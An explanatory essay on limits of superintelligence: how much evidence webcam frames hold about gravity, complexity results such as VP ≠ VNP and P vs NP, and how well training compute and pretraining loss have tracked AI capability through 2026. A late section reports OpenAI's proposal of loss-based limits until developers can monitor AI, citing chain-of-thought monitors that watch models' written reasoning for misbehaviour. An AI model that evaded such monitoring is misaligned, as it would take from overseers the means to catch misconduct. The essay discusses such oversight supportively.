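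### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) makes nearly the opposite claim, that an ideal reasoner needs very little data. In its story, the stars begin to flash a message as a series of pictures, sent years apart. People on Earth work out the physics of the senders' universe from a handful of these pictures, and eventually outwit the senders. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one.

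Counting bits gives a rough test. A webcam frame with 640 × 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel holds 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold 22 million. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a theory that takes n bits to write down needs about n bits of evidence to make up for its low starting weight. If general relativity took 10,000 bits, which is only a guess, the three frames would hold about 2,000 times as many bits as the theory needs.

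But most of those bits describe leaves, shadows and camera noise. The apple's height in each frame is one of 480 rows, which is about 9 bits, or 27 for all three frames. It takes two of the heights to establish where the apple was and how fast it was moving, which leaves only about 9 bits for measuring its acceleration. Other parts of the picture, such as a blade of grass bending under its own weight, could add evidence about physics, but there is no reason to think they add thousands of bits about gravity.

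The frames are even less use for choosing between Einstein's theory and Newton's. At the Earth's surface, the two differ by about 7 parts in 10 billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 22 millimetres by the third, so the theories disagree about its position by some 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If two predictions differ by δ and the measurement has a random error of σ, the average evidence in favour of the right one is

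δ² / 2σ² nats

With an error of one millimetre, this comes to about 10⁻¹⁶ nats, which is negligible. Greater intelligence can't increase it, because the camera never recorded the difference.

Yudkowsky's claim survives in a narrower form, since he wrote only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable theory before it has seen any frames, so the claim is about how well a mind can generate hypotheses. Finding them takes computation, which an ideal reasoner has without limit. A real reasoner's computation is limited, so much of the regularity in the data would still look like noise to it. A machine might well think of general relativity with far less evidence than physicists had in 1915, but it would need better measurements than a webcam provides to learn whether the theory was true. Astronomers had already compared observations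 made over more than a hundred years and found that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

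## Which problems stay hard whatever the algorithm

Even with perfect measurements, some answers may take too long to work out. A delivery company can know every address and distance and still be unable to find the shortest set of routes before its vans must leave. Such a problem limits every intelligent machine only if no fast method can exist, and computer scientists can rarely prove that. For most problems they call hard, they know only that nobody has found a fast method yet.

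Problems that seem hard sometimes turn out to be easy. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Nobody had a method that was provably fast and always right until 2002, when three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found one. Four decades earlier, Karatsuba had found a faster way to multiply large numbers than was thought possible.

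In the best-known proof that a problem has no general solution, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. But the proof rules out only a checker that always gives an answer. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that a checker that may answer "don't know" is possible, and that programmers can keep improving it to answer in more cases. As with Rice's theorem, an AI improving its own code needs answers only about that code.

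### An average over all possible problems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all methods of searching or learning perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose three switches control a lamp. The switches have eight settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees what the lamp does in five settings and has to predict the other three. Whatever it saw, eight rules still fit. For each unseen setting, the lamp is on under four of those rules and off under the other four. Averaged over the eight rules, any prediction is therefore right half the time, even if the learner is a superintelligence.

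The theorem depends on giving every rule the same weight. With 20 switches there are about a million settings and 2^1,048,576 rules, of which fewer than 2^1,000 have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the rest have no pattern to learn. Real problems come from a world with a great deal of pattern, which scientists predict far better than chance. If simpler rules get more weight, as in Solomonoff's method, the theorem no longer applies. A learner still has to favour some rules over others before it sees any data, which limits how neutral it can be but not how capable.

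### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit in 2006 that does not involve an average. Say that a predictor masters a sequence of bits if, after some point, it gets every next bit right. Legg asked how complex a predictor p must be to master every computable sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most n. The answer is

K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant. The proof uses Putnam's trick of a program that runs p and always writes down the opposite of its prediction. This program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence it produces has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. Since p gets every bit of it wrong, the sequence must be more complex than n.

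Legg showed that no short program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. He also showed that predictors of roughly n bits do exist for sequences of up to n bits of complexity. But beyond some level of complexity, no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove that a predictor is this powerful, so developers would have to rely on tests.

In practice, something other than this limit constrains real models. The theorem would allow the earlier 8-billion-parameter model to learn to predict every sequence that a program as large as its 32-gigabyte file can generate, and no real model comes close. The sequence that defeats the predictor is also very unusual, because producing it requires running a copy of the predictor. The limit could therefore matter against an opponent who has stolen the model, but not when predicting the weather.

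### Counting the steps

Computational lower bounds limit how fast a problem can be solved, but most of them depend on some restriction on which steps are allowed. The order of a shuffled deck of cards carries 226 bits, and comparing two cards gives at most 1 bit, so any method that sorts by comparing cards needs at least 226 comparisons in the worst case. But someone with 52 labelled slots can put each card into its place in 52 moves. As Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, programs that sort numbers or text can avoid the comparison limit in a similar way.

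A few algorithms have little room left to get faster. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Any method for finding one has to read the weight of every link, because a link it skipped might belong in the tree. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an algorithm for this problem that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted in November 2026. It makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the size of the input, so no future method can beat it by more than a constant factor. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they themselves checked, simplified and clarified those ideas.

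Settling this question took decades, but the result will hardly speed up computation on any real network. The best earlier method without random choices was slower only by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The limit also doesn't hold if the problem has extra structure. For example, 1,000 points on a map have 499,500 straight-line links between them, but a program can work out all the lengths from the 1,000 positions.

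Another result from that month concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the operations in a neural network. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI proved the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.25. For n = 10,000, that is 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors, which could cancel the gain. The limit applies to multiplying arbitrary matrices exactly by arithmetic, so it doesn't limit how well a network can perform with fewer or less precise multiplications.

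### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

For a 2 × 2 table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds them all:

perm(A) = Σ over all orderings σ of a₁σ(1) × a₂σ(2) × … × aₙσ(n)

The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of every product formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, a 13 × 13 table already has more than six billion of these products. The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute because they allow a shortcut called Gaussian elimination, which needs about 1,400 steps for that table. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly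 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to assign every worker a different job.

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. He considered circuits that only add and multiply but can reuse earlier results. VP is the class of polynomials whose smallest circuits grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables. VNP also includes sums of exponentially many terms, where a circuit of that size can compute any single term. The permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, and if it is not in VP, the two classes differ.

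On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs, written by AI models and checked by computer, that VP ≠ VNP. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). By Anthropic's proof, any circuit for the permanent needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) steps

where c is a constant. A power of n such as nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so this limit eventually exceeds every power of n. It also covers formulas, which are circuits that can't reuse earlier results. Progress before this had been slow. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes a celebrated limit that applied only to circuits with restricted patterns of addition and multiplication. For unrestricted circuits, a result that had excited Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, was a lower bound of about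 n² log log n, hardly more than it takes to read the n² entries.

The new limit is still far below the number of steps any known method takes. If c were 1, a table with 1,000 rows would need at least 3 million steps, while known methods take about 10³⁰¹. The smallest possible circuit could be any size in between.

The proof also applies only to machines that add and multiply. An ordinary program can inspect individual digits and choose its next step accordingly, and as Fortnow explains, nobody has proved that such a program can't compute permanents quickly. The limit doesn't apply to approximations either. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised method that estimates the permanent of any table without negative entries to any desired accuracy, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. The method can, for example, estimate the number of job assignments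 to within 1%.

### Assumptions in place of proofs

When researchers can't prove a lower bound, they derive one from an assumption. Fortnow gives two examples in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). If the strong exponential-time hypothesis is true, no method can find the edit distance between two texts (the fewest single-letter changes that turn one into the other) much faster than the standard method, whose steps grow with the square of the length. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a vertex cover (a set of points that touches every link in a network) much smaller than twice the minimum size. Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either assumption in the near future.

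AI models settled both in October 2026, in opposite directions. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Under the hypothesis, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables for every method. OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms for which it grows more slowly. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions exactly, as UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes. The strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the strong one is false too, and the argument about edit distance no longer has a basis.

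OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, so the limit for vertex cover now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

### What P ≠ NP would leave possible

P is the class of yes-or-no problems a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying all possible groups. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would lead to fast methods for all of them.

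Nobody had proved whether P equals NP when Fortnow wrote the post on 3 December 2026. He believes they differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson puts the probability that they differ at 96%, and according to Root.cz he now feels for the first time that a proof may not be far off.

If P ≠ NP, that would restrict only exact answers to the worst cases as inputs grow without limit, which is much less than people often suppose. The table shows the largest problem a computer could solve with a trillion steps, and with a million times as many.

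| Steps needed for size n | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n¹⁰ | 15 | 63 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 |
| 2^(n/1000) | 39,900 | 59,800 |

In theory, a method that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as fast and one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps counts as slow, but the slow one is far more useful at these sizes. Theoretical speed is also a poor guide to the usefulness of the two algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that both are purely theoretical. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of them will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

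Those programs work because typical cases are much easier than the worst ones. Gwern cites a solver that handled a planning problem with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million conditions. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet a problem of this kind that they can't solve unless they look for one. Fortnow's main exception is codes, since cryptographers look for problems that nobody can solve.

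Approximate answers are often nearly as good as exact ones. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, so using it in 2003 without waiting for the proof would not have made the trip any longer. The whole computation took the equivalent of 85 years on one processor.

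Approximation appears to have limits too. One example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. But this is again a limit on guarantees for the worst networks, and a program may do much better on networks that arise in practice.

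### Whether hard problems flatten the returns to intelligence

Some people conclude from computational complexity that increases in intelligence will bring diminishing returns. Arle's Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis is a general version of this claim. In the row for 2ⁿ, for example, a million times as much computing raises the size of the largest solvable problem only from 39 to 59. If most important tasks are like this, a machine far more powerful than a person would solve only slightly larger problems, gain only slightly more from them, and change the world only a little.

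Planning is a good candidate for a problem that stays hard whatever the algorithm. argmin's *At least it's an ethos?* explains that finding the best plan under uncertainty is at best PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as anything in NP, and at worst impossible for any program. A superintelligence would therefore have to approximate, and could not be sure how good its plans were. This is a sound objection to a perfect planner, but people have the same difficulty, so it doesn't show how far a machine could surpass them.

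The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied the argument to machines that design better machines. If designing a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I², an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself. A more sensible reading is that each extra unit of computing power adds less intelligence than the last. In that case, an AI with four times the computing power could still double its intelligence. Even if the growth eventually levelled off, it might do so far above the human level.

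Games are evidence against the general argument. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that the hardest problems in mathematics would keep people in work, and cited chess and Go as games that computers had mastered. Gwern points out that these games are also hard in the theoretical sense, and that Go may be harder than anything in NP. Programs win without playing perfectly because they only have to approximate perfect play better than people do. The same has since happened in mathematics. Finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, and Fortnow acknowledges that AI models now find proofs he had not expected from them, without any fast method for NP.

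Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. At his peak, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen had a rating of 2882, against 3358 for the engine Komodo in 2016. The standard rating formula gives the engine an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If this were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Draws make the real figure somewhat different, since the formula counts each as half a win, but an advantage does accumulate over many decisions.

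This reply works best for competition. If one haulier's routes are 1% shorter than its rivals', it may take most of the market, but the world saves only 1% of the fuel. When the benefit depends on how good the answer is and not on beating a rival, the returns can flatten. After June 2003, for example, even the greatest possible intelligence could have shortened Helsgaun's tour of Sweden by at most 69 units. That limit comes from a proof about that one map, and it is much tighter than anything P ≠ NP would imply.

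Even so, the company that owns the vans doesn't need the shortest tour to achieve its goal of delivering goods. A more capable planner might move the warehouse, combine orders or persuade customers to collect their own parcels. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that steer worse than people do. Engineers put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots don't have to find their way by sight, which is harder.

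## How well compute and prediction loss have tracked AI capability

People who want to forecast or limit AI rely on quantities that developers can measure while training a model, because nobody can work out from the mathematics of hard problems how capable AI will be in a given year. Two of these quantities are training compute and pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text before any further training. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released figures they had previously kept secret, so it is now possible to check how closely compute and loss have tracked what models can do.

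### What the forecasts required and what developers used

Cotra's biological anchors, the 2020 estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, had medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said these models include some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

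A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 140 times as large as the one for the earlier 8-billion-parameter model. A brain would take 3,200 years to perform that many operations by Carlsmith's central estimate, but 26 hours by Dettmers's. Dettmers's claim that a machine needs as many operations as a brain is now hard to believe, because on his figures training a modern model takes only as many operations as about a day of human thought.

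The organisation METR tests such models on tasks and compares them with skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The strongest of these models may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, since Anthropic's statement covers only most of its own models and none of its competitors'.

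The table compares the anchors with that figure. The third column assumes that better methods have cut each requirement sixfold every year since 2020, a recent estimate of the rate.

| Anchor | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | After six years of sixfold gains | Multiple of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²³ | 0.002 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 600 |
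| Medium horizon | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 2 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³³ | 20 million |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³⁶ | 20 billion |

METR's results count most against the medium-horizon anchor, which assumes that feedback comes after hours or days of work. Models now do a day's programming after training that used thousands of times less compute than even the adjusted figure. These tests are little help in judging work such as running a company, where feedback takes years, so the long-horizon anchor could still be right.

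If methods improved sixfold a year, developers passed the lifetime anchor's adjusted compute requirement some time ago. Yet AI has not made the economy grow ten times as fast, which was Cotra's definition of transformative. Either the anchor was too low or methods improved by less than sixfold a year.

The short-horizon anchor fits best, with an adjusted requirement near the size of present training runs. But Cotra expected the requirement to halve only every three years, which would have left it at 2.5 × 10³⁰ in 2026. The low figure of 2 × 10²⁶ therefore depends on a faster decline than Cotra assumed. The original 10³¹ can't be checked either, because nobody is going to use that much compute to train a network of 2020 design. The evolution anchor is unaffected if one takes it as an upper limit.

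Including the experiments that led to a final training run would not close the gap. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. If they were all H100s and ran at full speed for a year, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, about 600 times fewer than the short-horizon anchor's original figure.

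The same article describes a break in the trend toward larger training runs. Each main GPT model before GPT-5 had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. In You's view, a run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up at least 200,000 chips, which OpenAI also needed for its users and experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve a model than making it larger. Judging progress in 2025 by the size of OpenAI's largest pretraining run would therefore have wrongly suggested a decline.

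### How fast better methods have cut the compute needed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes each year to reach a fixed result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used losses on standard texts, published between 2012 and 2023, to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year.

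That method misses any improvement that does not show up in the loss. It is harder to use test scores, because old models get almost nothing right on new tests, and new models get almost everything right on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, solves this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The researchers look for the values that best fit all the known scores:

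expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index rates models and tests on the same scale, where a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests.

The index allows a comparison between better methods and more compute. In simplified form, suppose that ten times the compute raises a model's capability by a points, and that a year of better methods raises it by b points with the compute held fixed. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of

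10^(b/a)

Ho and colleagues' estimate is about sixfold, which makes b roughly 0.78 times a. Over six years, the difference between 2.8 and 6 compounds to a factor of about 90. At the slower rate, the short-horizon anchor's requirement for 2026 would be 2 × 10²⁸ instead of 2 × 10²⁶.

Aaron Scher estimated much faster rates, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the least compute needed for a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches that level. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* lists several examples of quick catch-up from 2024, including the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on a number of tests.

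The objection is that later models often have help from larger ones. According to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI, Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it and instead used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers. Counting only Sonnet's own training leaves out the compute used to train Opus. If a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train and the larger model that helped train it took 10²⁵, counting both makes the total 11 times as large.

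Catch-up rates also don't apply to abilities that no model has reached yet. If the short-horizon requirement had fallen 60-fold every year since 2020, transformative AI would now take 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The 8-billion-parameter model used more than 3,000 times that much compute, and it is not transformative.

There may not even be a single rate for new abilities. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the gains since 2012. They removed inventions from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. Judging from the literature, all the others probably contributed another factor of less than ten. Earlier estimates put the total gain at a factor of tens of thousands.

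Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at several scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains more from each increase in compute than the LSTM, an older design that works through a text one word at a time. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for the old design and as C^(−q) for the new one, and that the two are equally good at some compute C₀. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

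(C/C₀)^(q/p − 1)

If q is 20% larger than p, the new design's advantage is 16-fold at a million times C₀ and 250-fold at a trillion times C₀. On this basis, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a nearly 7,000-fold total gain, most of it from the move to transformers. Gains for small models have been far slower.

So we can't safely apply a rate measured on one size of model to a training run a million times larger, as the third column of the anchor table does. The finding also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters treated better methods as a steady reduction in the compute needed. And it helps explain how Kaplan can write both that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress and that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If some methods help only at large scale, researchers need a lot of compute to discover them.

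### OpenAI's record of its own loss

Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when developers improve their methods as well as when they use more chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 that the company has used this loss as its main measure of progress for years.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set of company code. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could reason productively by writing out intermediate steps. Abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that Pachocki calls transformative appeared below 0.8. If these figures are in nats per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct next token has risen from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

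The last of these figures comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, groundbreaking results began after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also suggests that AI research could see a sudden run of discoveries as soon as 2027.

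The mathematics result is better evidence than the rest of the series, since OpenAI gave the old and new models the same kind of problem. It still doesn't isolate the effect of loss, because the new model may also have had better training after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi asks how much of the connection between loss and ability arises because everything about these models improves over time. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

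That gap in knowledge is Pachocki's reason for caution. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date. Mint's *Explained* quotes his argument that loss would remain a usable benchmark no matter how much of the research AI does.

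### The steep fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots OpenAI's losses for 13 models against their release dates. The best fit with two straight lines bends in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the first rate and 11 months at the second.

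The ratio of seven is approximate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. A straight line also fits the years before 2026 poorly. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart, but by only 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released two years later. As thezvi points out, the loss differed little even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's loss had roughly levelled off before it began falling again in 2026.

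On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have given more weight to an ordinary explanation for the steep fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had fixed its problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up and then used chips it already had, the loss would drop suddenly without any change in the underlying pace of research. Pachocki similarly attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although AI did contribute to the design of the latest models.

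If OpenAI reached 0.76 in the second half of 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 was about 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate METR found for 2022 to 2025 and about a quarter of the 0.156 a year since then. So some of the bend probably comes from delayed progress, and it would be rash to extrapolate the recent rate far into the future. But we can't show that the delay explains the whole bend until there are more models on the new line.

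Toby Ord, the philosopher who compared the information in rewards and text, worries instead that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. A sample of one company's code could mislead if, for example, later models had trained on newer code that resembles the test files. They would then predict those files better without being better at anything else. thezvi doubts that the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

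Anthropic measured its models on different text, so its data provide a partial check. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat. An accident of OpenAI's test data would not have affected Anthropic's results, so it is unlikely to fully explain the faster fall.

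Changing the tokenizer can also make losses hard to compare. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not allow for this. A larger vocabulary splits the same file into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 0.05, rather than the published difference of 0.006. Loss may therefore have improved more during the flat years than the published numbers show. The tokenizer change came too early to explain the fall in 2026.

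For the same reason, companies can't directly compare their models' losses. Microsoft was able to compare one of its models with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the test set and both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might in future have to report bits per byte and agree on new test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's published curves can be compared.

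### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki presents the losses alongside capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with those that Epoch AI publishes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

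| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both but scores 12 points less than o3, so a minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

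The table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both trained without the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Among models of different sizes with similar training, loss has predicted scores on multiple-choice tests better than either size or compute. Loss seems to predict how capable a model is after pretraining much better than how capable it will be once development is finished, which it predicts poorly.

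Prediction loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, for two reasons. The simpler one is that OpenAI and Anthropic measure the loss of the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning begins. o1 presumably has the same loss as GPT-4o because it started from the same pretrained model, or one very like it.

But measuring the loss afterwards would hardly help, because reinforcement learning improves the model's chance of solving a problem, which barely affects the loss. As in the earlier example of a one-token answer, raising the chance of success from 1% to 99% increases its log-probability by only 4.6 nats, or 0.0005 nats per token over an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Even if the whole change counted toward the loss, it would be too small to notice in OpenAI's series, and most of it would not count, because the test measures how well the model predicts code that somebody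 has already written. A model can become much better at solving problems without becoming any better at predicting details such as a particular programmer's variable names.

The test also requires a model to predict each token immediately, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Multiplying two six-digit numbers in one step is very hard for a network, but writing down the partial products and adding them is easy. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what models can do but does not reduce their loss.

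OpenAI's loss shows a sharp bend in 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index has a matching one. In a note of 5 December that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that this may be because a model's results depend both on its loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

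The earlier history fits their suggestion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. This speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models that had learned to use long reasoning and many attempts would have gained less on it. Recent reinforcement learning may also have neglected that kind of task.

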